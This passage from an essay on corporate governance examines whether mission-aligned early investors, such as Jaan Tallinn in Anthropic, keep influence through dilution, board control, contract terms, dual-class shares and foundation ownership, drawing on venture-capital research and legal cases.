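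Tallinn also hoped to influence the company early. He led Anthropic's $124 million Series A round but chose not to take a board seat. He wanted a director who shared his worries, so he argued for giving the seat to Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In an online exchange in 2025, Tallinn said he believed that Anthropic's founders hadn't wanted venture capital's profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. On the relationship view, choices like these can keep affecting a company long after the investor's votes have stopped mattering.

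Tallinn's other reason is unrelated to influence. He described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He thinks safety work needs more money if AI advances quickly, and shares in AI companies would probably be worth most in that case, so the investments work as a kind of insurance.

By 2023, Tallinn had concluded that the attempt to steer the labs hadn't worked. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor, after Anthropic and other labs he had funded didn't sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research. Anthropic said its policy was not to sign petitions. Tallinn complained that people at the labs worried in private but avoided public steps that would address the worry. He still thought Anthropic took safety more seriously than any other lab he had seen, and noted that it had delayed releasing its chatbot, Claude, to deal with safety concerns.

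A company can therefore be more careful than its competitors and still disappoint an investor who wanted the whole industry to slow down. When Tallinn invested, he was glad a safety-focused lab would exist, but he also called it "proliferation" because another competitor might speed up the race.

In a 2026 interview on the podcast Manifold, Tallinn said that as Anthropic's board had grown, each stakeholder had "less and less voice". He praised the company for delaying the release of a powerful model called Mythos, and said he had played no direct part in that decision. If he is right, Anthropic resisted commercial pressure without a push from the investor who led its Series A, which is encouraging for the mission but doesn't support the idea that early investors keep their influence.

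### Reasons to refuse

Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for an early design for digital money, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He didn't want to signal approval of the company's plans and its views on safety, or become involved in work that he believed made a catastrophe more likely. He also didn't want owning shares to bias what he thought and said about the company.

The conflict of interest gets worse as the investment succeeds, because the investor has more to lose by criticizing the company. Tallinn said the worry about signaling approval had made him hesitate too, but when he tried to imagine a world where he had declined, it didn't seem obviously better.

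The plan to give away the returns has a timing problem, because shares in a private company can rise enormously in value without producing any money to donate. Tallinn agreed that this was a big constraint on his giving, and that the plan doesn't work well if AI becomes dangerous very soon. An investor could raise the money by selling shares after a stock market listing or in a secondary sale, but would then give up the votes attached to them.

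Even if the money arrives in time, the investor still has to find a good use for it. Someone later asked Wei Dai whether he regretted his decision, given that the shares had reportedly risen 350-fold. He said he didn't, partly because he found it hard to identify people and projects he could trust not to do more harm than good. An investor who knows of excellent projects short of money should give the lost returns more weight than he did.

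### If someone else would have paid

Tallinn's main reply to his critics is that Anthropic didn't need him. He thinks well-known AI founders have little trouble raising money, and that Anthropic could have raised a similar amount elsewhere, perhaps at a higher valuation. That reply weakens his claim to have helped start a careful company as well as the charge that he helped start a dangerous one.

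The difference an aligned investor makes can be written as

difference = (1 − p) × C + V + R − S

where p is the chance that the company would have raised the money elsewhere on similar terms, and C is the effect of the company's existence, which may be good or bad. V is the value of the investor's voice compared with that of whoever would have invested instead. R is the good done with the returns, beyond what the same money could have done elsewhere, and S is the harm from seeming to endorse the company and from becoming biased.

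Suppose the vaccine company does 100 units of good, and there was a 90% chance that someone else would have funded it. Its first investor then gets credit for 10 units. If the company instead does 100 units of harm, the investor is responsible for 10. The easier the investor's money is to replace, the less credit or blame the investor gets for the company's existence, and the more the decision to invest depends on voice, returns and endorsement.

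A venture firm that loses its place in an Anthropic funding round to an aligned investor may put the money into a less careful lab. Displacing investors does the most good if they have no similar company to back, which seems unlikely in a field that attracts as much money as AI. If money were so scarce that turning one investor away reduced the total invested in AI, the aligned investor's own money would be helping the industry grow.

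The phrase "on similar terms" also matters, because an ordinary venture firm might have wanted a board seat, a say over any sale and a quick route to profit. If Anthropic could have avoided those demands only by finding aligned investors, then V was large, even if money was plentiful. But Weiss thinks investors may gladly accept even radical departures from standard terms if the founders are celebrated enough. Anthropic was in that position, having raised ten to twenty times the usual amount for a company at its stage.

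More recent evidence points the same way. The law firm Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026) reports that founders in sought-after AI rounds often limit investors' vetoes, for example by letting them block a sale only if it would return less than a set multiple of their money. But these deals took place about five years after Tallinn invested, and ChatGPT's success in between made investors much keener on AI. The evidence about what Anthropic could have obtained in 2021 is mostly Tallinn's own judgment, and he has an obvious reason to prefer to think he didn't speed up the race.

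Even if aligned investors offered better terms, the founders may deserve most of the credit for the strategy that followed. Anthropic's founders probably accepted investors like Tallinn because they already cared about safety. Competition may also have left investors little to influence. On Manifold, Tallinn said that until recently AI companies had hardly any free will, because they had to release the best model they could as quickly as possible.

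The reasoning about replaceable money can also go wrong when many people use it at once. Suppose ten like-minded investors each put money into a lab because they expect one of the other nine to step in if they don't. Each could be right, yet the lab might never have started if all ten had refused. Tallinn accepted that it was fair to criticize his decision both as a single choice and as a policy for people like him. Wei Dai was less sure that we can infer much about one person's decision from another's, and relied on his more ordinary reasons for refusing. It helps an investor to ask whether the replacement money would have come from people who don't share their concerns.

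Aligned investors' endorsement may have helped Anthropic more than their money did. Tallinn thought it plausible, though unclear, that having such investors helped the company recruit its first staff, and this help would have mattered more than the money if, as the dependence view holds, researchers were scarcer. Wei Dai's worry about signaling approval would then be stronger, because other investors could easily have replaced the money but not the reputation.

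By Tallinn's own account, the company would have found the money anyway, he has less say in it than he once did, and the help with recruitment is uncertain. The strongest remaining reason for the investment is the returns, which may do a great deal of good, but only if he can turn them into grants while the work they would fund can still make a difference. This argument for getting rich from AI and giving the money away would apply almost equally to an investor who never spoke to the founders.

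### What should happen if these views are right

If the dependence view is right, a company would sometimes change course because an important supplier or a large group of employees threatens to leave, even though the same people still control the board. Trustees would often have the votes to stop a profitable decision but choose not to use them. A supplier's influence would fall when the company finds a second source of computing power, even if the supplier keeps its shares.

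The effect of profit stakes can also be tested. If these stakes drive suppliers, a supplier that holds shares should press harder for growth than one that only sells services. If Weiss is right about the other ways suppliers profit, there should be little difference. If the superstakeholder argument is right, employees should usually side with profit when it conflicts with the mission, and those who have already sold many of their shares should be more willing to accept a costly safety measure than colleagues still waiting to sell.

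The relationship view predicts that early investors will affect a company mainly through the first directors, the first hires and the founders' habits. It also predicts that founders will keep consulting these investors after their share of the votes has become trivial. Finally, it predicts that companies that first took money from mission-aligned investors will behave differently from companies whose founders were equally committed to the mission but took ordinary venture money. If the two groups behaved the same way, the founders' beliefs would be enough to explain their companies' behavior.

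The argument for investing without lasting control depends on how much money reaches useful projects, and when. It includes no firm prediction about the company. An early investor could be right to have invested even if they lost every argument in the boardroom and the company acted exactly as it would have with someone else's money.

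## How much ownership and board power early investors lose

An early investor that never buys another share usually loses ownership over many rounds, but it can lose its vetoes in one or two. Its share of ordinary votes depends on how much of the company it owns, while its power to block decisions comes mostly from its preferred stock.

### Five rounds without buying more

Suppose the vaccine company's first investor holds 2 million of its 10 million shares, and the next five rounds sell 20%, 15%, 12%, 10% and 8% of the company. Those figures add up to 65, but each round dilutes only what the previous one left:

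20% × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.88 × 0.90 × 0.92 = 9.9%

The investor ends with about half of its original percentage, whatever order the rounds come in.

An early investor's share of the preferred stock shrinks much more than its share of the whole company. The investor owns all the preferred stock at first, because the founders and employees hold common stock. Each later round issues more preferred stock to other investors.

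| Round | Investor's share of the company | Investor's share of the preferred stock |
|---|---|---|
| Before the five rounds | 20.0% | 100% |
| Sells 20% | 16.0% | 44% |
| Sells 15% | 13.6% | 30% |
| Sells 12% | 12.0% | 23% |
| Sells 10% | 10.8% | 19% |
| Sells 8% | 9.9% | 16% |

Suppose the company can't be sold unless the preferred holders, voting together, approve. If approval takes a majority, the first investor loses its veto in the next round, while it still owns 16% of the company. If approval takes two thirds, the veto lasts one round longer. New shares for employees would further reduce the investor's share of the company, but not its share of the preferred stock.

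### What companies sell today

Carta, which makes software that startups use to record who owns their shares, publishes typical figures for how much of a company is sold in each funding round. Among software companies that raised money in roughly the first half of 2026, the median company sold 18% of itself in a seed round, 18% at Series A and 12% at Series B (Walker, 2026, *VC Startup Fundraising Benchmarks From 1000 Rounds*). SaaStr's *The Dilution Non-Story* gives a Carta figure for Series C of 9.6% in 2025, down from 12.5% in 2021. At these rates, an investor with 20% after the seed round would have 16.4% after Series A, 14.4% after Series B and 13.0% after Series C.

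The vaccine company would probably dilute its first investor faster. Walker writes in *Less Than 10 Percent of Seed Rounds Sell 30 Percent or More* that biotech founders should expect to sell 23–25% in each early round.

These medians also leave out some dilution because they cover only the main rounds. Walker (2026), in *Why Seed Round Dilution Is Falling for Founders*, points out that smaller "bridge" rounds and loans that convert into shares dilute founders too. The missing dilution may be large. SaaStr's *The State of Seed Today*, also based on Carta's data, puts the median founding team's stake at 56.2% after the seed round, 36.1% after Series A, 23.0% after Series B and 11.4% by Series D. If selling 18% in the Series A had been the only dilution after the seed round, the founders would still have held 46%.

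New shares for employees probably explain much of that gap, and they dilute early investors as well. But founders also lose ownership when they sell shares or leave, and the companies that reach Series A aren't the same group as those that raise a seed round. If an early investor's stake shrank as fast as the founders', a 20% stake after the seed round would fall to about 8% after Series B, instead of 14%. Most early investors' dilution is probably between these two cases.

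### The price of keeping up

An investor with a pro rata right can keep its percentage by buying that percentage of each new round. In Walker's sample, the median Series A raised $14.4 million and the median Series B $25 million. An investor with 10% after the seed round would have to pay about $1.4 million and then $2.5 million to stay at 10%. At the median seed valuation, the original 10% stake would have cost less than $3 million.

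An investor who owns 10% of a company would have to spend $6.5 billion to keep that share through a $65 billion round, far more than any ordinary seed fund could invest. The money would also preserve very little influence. If the round values the company at $1 trillion, including the new money, the company sells a 6.5% stake, and an investor who doesn't take part falls from 10% to 9.35%. A mission-aligned investor could surely find a better use for $6.5 billion than keeping 0.65 percentage points of the votes.

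The pro rata right costs much less to use in early rounds. At the median Series A, the investor pays about $800,000 for each percentage point of ownership it avoids losing, compared with $10 billion in the trillion-dollar round. An investor who wants to keep its votes therefore gets more for its money by using the right in the first rounds after its own, and perhaps leaving it unused later.

### Who controls the board

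Shareholders' vetoes can only block a company's actions, whereas the board can initiate them, since it hires and fires the chief executive and decides whether to propose a sale or a stock market listing. Ewens and Malenko (2025), in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, traced the boards of 7,780 American startups that raised venture money between 2002 and 2017. They combined the companies' SEC filings with a commercial database and classified directors as investors, executives or independents, checking many of them by hand.

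Ewens and Malenko count a board as controlled by one side, either investors or executives (including founders), if that side has more than half the seats, or exactly half while the other side has fewer. They call all other boards shared. On a typical shared board, an independent director can break a tie between the two sides.

After the first venture round, founders and executives controlled 48% of boards, investors controlled 20%, and control of the other 32% was shared. The median board after the second round had two executives, two investors and one independent. By the fourth round, investors controlled 62% of boards. Founders' falling ownership explained only part of this shift, which is evidence against the simplest dilution view, that control follows the size of each side's stake.

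The averages also give a rough idea of what happens to an early investor who keeps one seat throughout.

| Venture round | Average number of directors | Average number of investor directors | One director's share of the board's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.6 | 1.3 | 28% |
| Second | 4.6 | 2.0 | 22% |
| Third | 5.3 | 2.6 | 19% |
| Fourth | 5.8 | 3.1 | 17% |

One seat therefore loses about two fifths of its voting weight over three more rounds, assuming the investor keeps it. That is less severe than losing a veto, but later investors may ask for the seat.

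The independent director can matter more than either side's seats while the board is evenly split. Ewens and Malenko found that independents with a tie-breaking vote were more common when one of the investors had an unusual record of replacing chief executives, and less common when the investors had backed the same founder before. They conclude that these directors are there to settle disputes. An early investor might therefore gain more by helping to choose the independent director than by holding its own seat. But independents seem to move closer to investors over time. About 20% had past professional ties to either side in the first round and 30% by the fourth, mostly to investors.

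Founders have also become harder to outvote. Investors controlled about 60% of boards after the second round among startups that first raised venture money in 2003, but only about 25% among those that first raised it in 2013. This may be partly because startups needed less money. After Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, internet startups didn't have to buy as much hardware. In the industries that benefited most, investors' control of first-round boards fell by about a quarter relative to other industries.

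A company that needs billions might instead have to give investors more of its board. But Ewens and Malenko also found that founders kept control more often when they had more bargaining power, for example when investors were paying high prices for shares in the founders' industry. A company that needs billions and has investors competing to provide the money faces both pressures, and the averages don't show which would be stronger.

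### Founders' control and early investors' control

Most of this research measures how control is split between founders and investors as a group, but a mission-aligned investor needs to know how it is split among those investors. Ewens and Malenko treat all of a company's investors as fully aligned, and so do Kaplan and Strömberg. A hedge fund taking over a charitable foundation's board seat would therefore not count as a change in control in either study. In Kaplan and Strömberg's sample, investors held a majority of board seats in 25% of rounds, founders did in 14%, and neither did in 61%.

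The group of investors also gets bigger. In Kaplan and Strömberg's sample, about three venture firms took part in the average first round and between six and seven in rounds four and later. Together, the investors had a majority of shareholder votes, even if the company performed well, in 41% of first rounds and 71% of those later rounds. An early investor could therefore lose influence within the group even as the group gained control of the company.

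Ewens and Malenko defend pooling investors by arguing that disputes among them matter less than disputes with founders, partly because existing investors influence who invests next and probably choose people they agree with. This is reasonable for venture firms that all want the highest return, but less convincing if only the first investor would give up money for the mission. Still, early investors may be able to keep some influence by helping choose later investors, since they may not then need to outvote them.

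None of these researchers recorded investors' social aims, so their results don't show whether mission-aligned investors keep more control than others. They might keep more if they accept a lower return in exchange for stronger rights, or less because individuals and small foundations often can't afford the later rounds. Ewens and Malenko's sample also leaves out startups that never raised money from a traditional American venture firm, including any funded entirely by philanthropists.

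Founders' control after a company goes public is better documented. Broughman and Fried (2018), in *Do Founders Control Start-Up Firms that Go Public?*, started with 18,809 American companies that first raised venture money between 1990 and 2012. About 10% went public by the end of 2012. Broughman and Fried checked whether a founder was chief executive and how many votes the founders had in a random sample of 652 of the companies that went public.

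| | Just after listing | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| A founder is chief executive | 41% | 21% |
| A founder is chief executive and the founders have at least 30% of votes | about 7% | 2.5% |

The third-year percentages count companies that had left the stock market as cases where the founder lost control. More than a third of the sample had left by then, often because another company bought them. Broughman and Fried also calculate that when a startup's founders first took venture money, they had only a 0.4% chance of leading a public company for three years with at least 30% of the votes. This figure is low mostly because few startups ever go public, so it is weak evidence of how much control founders lose by going public.

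Early investors who expected to influence a company through its founder should find the table worrying, because in most of these companies the founder wasn't running the business by the time it listed. But the sample ends with companies that listed in 2012, and Broughman and Wansley (2023) describe venture firms that increasingly give founders more control and promise not to replace them. So the relationship with the founder may last longer now. It may also matter more, because a founder who can't be outvoted can ignore any investor, including an early one.

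### How particular rights end

The first investor's contract often shapes the ones that follow. Bengtsson and Sensoy (2009), in *Changing the Nexus*, compared 227 venture contracts, most of them from 2006 and 2007, with the contract from the same company's previous round. They looked at six terms that affect how investors get paid. In 58% of cases, none had changed, even though most of the companies had launched products, hired new executives or otherwise changed their business between rounds. This supports Hron's expectation that the first professional round sets the starting point for later bargaining, at least on financial terms. The study didn't have complete data on votes and board seats.

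**Seniority** decides who gets paid first if the company is sold or closes. In Bengtsson and Sensoy's sample, new investors ranked above the previous round in 45% of cases and equal to it in the rest. Suppose the vaccine company's first investor put in $5 million, later investors put in $95 million, and the company is sold for $60 million. If they all rank equally, the first investor gets $3 million. If the later investors rank first, the first investor gets nothing. Seniority can therefore wipe out money that the first investor had planned to give away, though it doesn't take away any votes.

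**Pay-to-play terms**, which appeared in 23% of the contracts, require investors to keep funding the company to keep their special rights. An investor who doesn't buy its portion of a new round typically has its preferred stock converted into common stock. It may own the same number of shares afterwards, but it can no longer vote with the preferred holders or claim its money back before common stockholders. This is especially hard on an individual or small foundation that spent all it could afford on the first round.

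Companies also renegotiate old contracts. Bengtsson and Sensoy found that earlier investors gave up shares or lost all their special rights in only 6% of cases. Smaller changes were much more common. They appeared in about half of a random subset of 40 and nearly always made the old contract more like the new one. Kaplan and Strömberg found renegotiated terms in about 30% of later rounds, but they think they missed some because their data were incomplete.

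Poor performance makes these losses more likely. Bengtsson and Sensoy (2015) report that when a company has done badly between rounds, existing investors tend to let new ones rank above them or give up their rights altogether. So even when investors as a group take control of a failing company from its founders, as Kaplan and Strömberg found, the earliest investors may lose rights to the newest. A first investor who can't put in more money may be in the weakest position.

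Early investors lose the vetoes in the first table because of **merged class votes**. A company can avoid this by giving the first series of preferred stock its own vote on certain decisions. Later investors have good reason to resist, because a separate vote lets someone with a small stake hold up a sale. Delaware law gives a series its own vote on a charter change that harms it but not the other series, though not on a change that treats all the preferred stock alike.

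Early investors' remaining vetoes mostly protect their money, as do those in the NVCA's model terms. In *Covenants in Venture Capital Contracts*, Bengtsson found more vetoes in contracts that promised investors larger fixed payments.

**Drag-along clauses** require investors to vote for a sale of the company once certain groups have approved it, usually including a set share of the preferred holders. The vaccine company's first investor could have blocked a sale when it held all the preferred stock, but with 16% it might have to vote for one it believes will end the mission. Bengtsson and Sensoy note that they can't tell from their data how often companies use these clauses, because the clauses are usually in private agreements between investors and not in the public filings they studied.

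**Conversion at listing** ends any remaining special rights. Contracts provided for it in 95% of the funding rounds Kaplan and Strömberg studied, and the median contract required a listing price three times what investors had just paid. After a successful listing, the first investor would have 9.9% of the votes and no special rights.

### What directors owe when investors want to sell

An early investor with a board seat might hope that its director will block a sale that would harm the mission, or force through one that would help it. The best-known Delaware case on conflicts over selling a company involved Trados, a translation-software company whose venture investors wanted to sell. Trados sold for $60 million in 2005. Managers received about $7.8 million under a bonus plan, and preferred shareholders received $52.2 million of the $57.9 million they were due under their contracts. Common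 shareholders received nothing, and one sued.

The two groups can disagree. Suppose a company could sell itself today for $60 million, and its preferred holders are entitled to the first $58 million. If it waits, it is equally likely to be worth $30 million or $100 million.

| | Preferred holders get | Common holders get | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell now | $58 million | $2 million | $60 million |
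| Wait (average result) | $44 million | $21 million | $65 million |

Waiting is better for the company as a whole, but the preferred holders would rather sell because they bear most of the loss if things go badly and get little of the gain if things go well.

In its 2013 Trados decision, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that preferred holders must generally rely on their contracts to protect their special rights. When those rights conflict with the interests of common shareholders, directors should favor the common shareholders, as long as the company keeps its contractual promises. The court found that the Trados board had followed an unfair process because it never properly considered the common shareholders' interests. But it also found that the common shares had been worth nothing before the sale, so getting nothing was a fair price and the directors owed no damages.

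Under the ruling, a director chosen by a later investor can't lawfully support a sale just because that investor's fund needs the cash. This helps an early investor who holds common stock, perhaps after a pay-to-play term converted its shares, although the result in Trados suggests that winning this argument may not bring any money. But the duty concerns the company's value, so in an ordinary corporation a director chosen by a mission-aligned investor can't block a good offer only because the buyer would abandon the mission. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to consider the mission.

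Shareholders are generally freer than directors to vote as they like. An early investor who wants the power to block a sale for the sake of the mission should therefore seek a shareholder veto rather than rely on a friendly director.

### Leaving by choice

Many early investors give up their influence when they exit, before anyone takes it from them. Venture funds have deadlines, and Broughman and Fried write that investors generally expect a startup to be sold or listed within five to seven years of its first venture round. After a listing, investors usually have to wait 180 days before they begin selling their shares, and their directors then start to leave the board. Some funds instead hand the shares to their own backers, which spreads the votes among people who may never have met the founders.

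Investors without a deadline also have reasons to sell. A foundation with $50 million might have put $5 million into the vaccine company and now have a stake worth $500 million, which is more than 90% of its wealth. If the share price halved, the foundation would lose several times the value of everything else it owns. Its trustees could have complete faith in the company and still think it irresponsible to keep all the shares.

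Making grants also reduces a foundation's stake. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year. If a foundation sold 5% of its remaining shares every year to fund its grants, a 9.9% stake would fall to about 5.9% after ten years, even if the company issued no new shares. The foundation could give the shares themselves to charities, but it would lose the votes attached to them.

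An investor like Tallinn, who hopes to give the returns away, could reduce the loss of influence by selling to another mission-aligned investor, if one with enough money can be found. Otherwise, the case for selling is strongest when the investor's remaining votes are unlikely to change any decision and good projects need the money soon.

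## Whether dual-class shares, foundations and benefit charters last

When the vaccine company listed on the stock market, its first investor would have about a tenth of the votes and none of its special rights. Founders and early backers who want to keep some control after the listing can give certain shares extra votes, hand control to a foundation or trust, or write the mission into the charter. Researchers have followed hundreds of companies with extra-vote shares, but only a couple of dozen benefit corporations have listed.

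### Extra votes for some shares

A company with dual-class shares usually sells the public shares with one vote each, while insiders keep shares with ten. Both kinds normally earn the same dividends. If a founder owns a fraction f of the company in ten-vote shares and everyone else has one-vote shares, then

founder's share of the votes = 10f ÷ (1 + 9f)

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder needs only one eleventh of the company, about 9%, to hold half the votes. When SpaceX listed in June 2026, Elon Musk held about 42% of the cash-flow rights and more than 80% of the votes (Adams and Ferreira, 2026, *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*).

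An early investor gains from this only if its own shares carry the extra votes. Suppose the vaccine company goes public when its founder owns 25% and its first investor owns 9.9%.

| Who has ten votes a share | Founder's votes | First investor's votes | Everyone else's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25% | 9.9% | 65% |
| Only the founder | 77% | 3% | 20% |
| The founder and the first investor | 60% | 24% | 16% |

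If only the founder gets extra votes, the first investor loses more than two thirds of its voting power without selling any shares. If both get them, the investor's voting power more than doubles, though the founder can still outvote everyone else.

Founders usually get most of the extra voting power from dual-class shares. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) examined dual-class companies whose founders still had a leading role. At the end of the listing year, the founders' share of the votes was about 21 percentage points larger than their share of the company. For the other directors and officers, the difference was less than 2 points.

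Some companies give high-vote shares to a broad group of pre-listing investors. MSCI's *The Performance Record of Control Skew in US IPOs* (2026) lists Airbnb and Snowflake as examples. But high-vote shares typically convert to ordinary shares when sold, so early investors lose their extra votes as they cash out, and those who keep their high-vote shares end up with a larger share of the votes.

This happened at Google. In 2005, its two founders owned 26.3% of the company and had 55.6% of the votes. By early 2014, they had sold more than a third of their high-vote shares and owned only 13.9%, yet they still had 55.7% of the votes. Other holders of the high-vote class had sold even more. On the share counts that Cremers and colleagues give, the votes carried by those holders' high-vote shares fell from about 32% of the total to 11%. If only the founders had sold, their votes would have fallen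 to 43.5%, so Google's early backers helped the founders keep their majority by selling.

### Why more founders get them

Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counts 37 dual-class companies among the 90 that listed in the US in 2025, or 41%. The average since 1980 is about 10%. The 2025 figure may be unusually high, since it was 22% in 2024, but the long-term rise is clear. Adams and Ferreira select companies differently and get about 35% for 2025. They also find that dual-class companies made up around 95% of the market value of that year's technology listings, because the largest companies are the most likely to have dual-class shares.

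Aggarwal, Eldar, Hochberg and colleagues, in *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs*, attribute the increase in dual-class listings to founders' bargaining power. Private money has become easier to find, so a founder who dislikes the terms of a listing can wait. In their sample of nearly 6,000 listings, as described by Adams and Ferreira, founder-controlled dual-class companies rose from 3% of listings in 1994–2006 to almost a fifth in 2017–2019, while those with other kinds of controller became no more common. Software companies also became more likely to list under their founders' control after cloud computing reduced their need for money from 2006.

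A large supply of private capital strengthens founders, but needing a lot of it seems to weaken their position. Among venture-backed companies in the same data, founders had less control at those that had been through more funding rounds. A founder whose company needs billions may therefore not keep as much control.

The bargaining explanation also doesn't account for why founders want the votes. Adams and Ferreira point out that founders in a strong bargaining position could ask for a higher price instead. Field and Lowry, whose work they review, think many founders want to protect themselves from shareholders, partly because mutual funds are less willing to support the directors of newly listed dual-class companies. A founder devoted to a mission and one who simply likes being in charge would both ask for control, and they could sign the same charter.

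### How long the extra votes last

A charter can include a sunset clause, which ends the extra votes on a set date or after a set event. Jenkins (2025), in *Dual Class*, quotes a count of 259 US dual-class companies, almost four fifths of which had such a clause. Only 24 had a time limit. Another 120 had a clause that takes effect when the insiders' stake falls below a set level. Most founders can therefore keep their extra votes for longer by limiting how many shares they sell.

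Few companies give up dual-class shares early. Of the 695 dual-class companies that Cremers and colleagues followed, 124, or 18%, moved to one vote per share within nine years of listing, most often in years four to six. Many of these cases had nothing to do with founders. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Do Companies Going Public Choose Controversial Governance Structures* (2022) reports that among dual-class companies that a parent corporation had partly sold to the public, 30% switched within five years, compared with 6% of other dual-class companies. The parent was often preparing to sell the whole business.

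Ordinary shareholders can rarely force a company to abolish dual-class shares. According to Minerva Analytics' *The Dual-Class Debate* (2025), their proposals to do so consistently fail, as they did in 2025 at Alphabet, Meta and UPS. Companies can also extend a time limit on dual-class shares. The Trade Desk and Wise each got shareholders to approve an extension by putting it in the same vote as an unrelated proposal.

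Extra votes seem to protect a company from a sale more than they protect its chief executive's job. Aran, Broughman and Pollman compared 79 venture-backed dual-class companies with similar single-class ones, in research that Adams and Ferreira summarize. Buyers acquired 16% of the dual-class companies and 32% of the others. The annual chance that the chief executive would leave for reasons other than a sale was about the same, at 7.0% and 7.6%, though a founder can step down as chief executive and keep the votes. The lower sale rate is encouraging for an early investor who mainly fears a sale, but the sample is small and the two groups may have differed in ways the matching did not account for.

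### The argument over expiry dates

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017) argue in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* that extra votes should expire after a fixed period, such as 10 or 15 years, unless shareholders unconnected to the controller vote to extend them. Their main example is Sumner Redstone, whose control of the media company Viacom looked attractive to investors in 1990. By 2016, he was 93 and facing a lawsuit over his mental competence, and public investors could do nothing even though they owned about 90% of the company.

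Bebchuk and Kastiel also explain why controllers don't fix the problem themselves. A founder who owns 10% of a $10 billion company might value control at $200 million. If giving up the extra votes would raise the company's value to $11 billion, the founder's shares would gain only $100 million, so the founder would refuse, even though shareholders as a group would gain $1 billion. A founder who owned 40% would gain $400 million and agree. Founders therefore have less reason to give up control as they sell shares.

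Market values fit this account fairly well. Cremers and colleagues matched 563 dual-class companies with single-class companies of similar size, industry and profitability, and compared their Tobin's Q, the ratio of market value to the book value of assets. At the end of the listing year, the dual-class companies' average ratio was 14% higher. The advantage had gone by year five, and from about year seven their average ratio was lower. Over the same period, the average gap between insiders' votes and their ownership grew from 14.7 to 22.7 percentage points, and the companies where it widened lost the most value. However, companies that investors are especially keen on may be able to insist on dual-class shares, in which case the early advantage would reflect that enthusiasm and fade with it.

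Critics of expiry dates reply that a date is a poor guide to when a founder stops being useful. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2019) notes that Steve Jobs launched the iPhone long after Apple listed. In *The Problem of Sunsets*, Fisch and Solomon (2019) would rather tie the end of the extra votes to events, such as the founder's death or departure, a transfer of the shares, or a large fall in the founder's stake. They also worry that an approaching deadline gives the founder bad incentives, and that institutional investors might not vote well on whether to extend it.

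Choosing when a founder's extra votes should end is harder for a mission-aligned investor than for one who cares only about returns. An expiry date gives the investor some voting power back if it still holds ordinary shares, but the other ordinary shareholders together gain far more. Ending the extra votes on an event such as the founder's death may suit the investor better, because a mission that depends on one person's beliefs is most at risk then. The voting power still goes to shareholders in general unless the charter directs it elsewhere.

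### What share prices leave out

Researchers disagree about whether dual-class companies make good investments. In Ritter's data on listings since 1980, they trailed the market by an average of 6.7 percentage points over three years, while single-class companies trailed it by 22 points. Among listings that raised at least $1 billion between 2011 and 2021, MSCI found that the median company with unequal votes trailed the market by 22.4 points a year, compared with 16 for the others. The samples and periods differ, and a few huge successes affect medians much less than averages.

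Neither result measures whether a company kept its mission. In Hart and Zingales's example, the company is worth more if it pollutes, so a founder who used extra votes to keep it clean would look like a bad manager in data on share prices. The control that Bebchuk and Kastiel's founder refuses to sell might be worth $200 million because it provides personal benefits such as private jets, or because it lets the founder keep vaccine prices low.

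Better evidence would compare what the companies did when their missions began to cost them money, such as whether they raised prices or closed a costly program. *The Social Costs (and Benefits) of Dual-Class Stock* (Shill, 2023) at least considers the effects on society separately from the effects on shareholders.

### Control by a foundation

Foundation-owned companies often have dual-class shares too, but the high-vote class belongs to an organization with a written purpose. The Carlsberg Foundation, which the brewer J. C. Jacobsen set up in 1876, owns about 30% of Carlsberg and has more than 70% of the votes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the drug maker Novo Nordisk and has about 77% of the votes. Neither foundation has heirs who might want to sell. The Carl Zeiss Foundation, which the physicist Ernst Abbe created in 1889, owns all of the German optics company Carl Zeiss,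 and its statutes forbid it to sell the shares.

A foundation that must keep a large stake can make it hard for its company to raise money. Until 2007, the Carlsberg Foundation's charter required it to own at least 51% of the brewer's capital. The foundation changed the rule because Carlsberg wanted to make a large acquisition. It now has to keep 51% of the votes but only 25% of the capital, and in 2008 Carlsberg raised about 30 billion Danish kroner by selling new shares. Zeiss has instead sold stakes in its subsidiaries. For example, the chip-equipment maker ASML, Zeiss's biggest customer for chipmaking optics, paid €1 billion for 24.9% of the subsidiary that makes them.

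Both companies therefore raised large sums from outsiders while their foundations stayed in control. But they were over a century old and profitable by then, so they could choose what to sell and when. A young company that will run out of cash within a year has much less bargaining power, and investors may refuse to buy shares that a foundation can always outvote.

Foundations also use their power. In October 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation demanded a faster and wider change of directors than the drug maker's board would accept. The chair and six other independent directors agreed to leave, and the foundation's chair became chair of the company's board. The dispute was over how to recover after Novo Nordisk lost market share in weight-loss drugs. It shows that a foundation with less than a third of the shares can replace a board, but not that it would do so to defend a social purpose at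 the expense of profit.

Most of the statistical evidence comes from Denmark, where foundations control many of the largest companies. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often than other companies, borrowed less, and survived longer. The figures usually quoted from this research are that about 60% of foundation-owned companies last 40 years, compared with about 10% of others. Hansmann and Thomsen reported that foundation-owned companies are also about as profitable as their competitors.

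Some of the difference in survival is surely due to selection, because founders rarely set up a foundation to own a company that is about to fail. If half of all companies disappeared in their first decade, and a tenth of the remainder in each decade after that, about 36% of new companies would last 40 years, while about 66% of ten-year-old companies would last another 40. Companies that a foundation took over at age ten would therefore seem nearly twice as likely to last 40 years as new companies, even if foundation ownership had no effect.

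Survival figures can also count a company as lost when a competitor buys it, even if the business carries on. A foundation that can't or won't sell prevents this. That matters to an early investor who fears a sale, but it doesn't mean the foundation made the company stronger. The best-known examples, such as Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and Zeiss, are a further selection because they are famous for having succeeded, and a foundation whose company went bankrupt decades ago has no company left to study.

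A foundation that controls a company is difficult to remove. In Denmark, even changing the foundation's charter generally requires official approval. The Carlsberg case shows that the rules can still change when the foundation's own board wants them to. A foundation can lose control if its company fails, or if the company needs a rescue and the rescuers insist on taking over.

### Golden shares and purpose trusts

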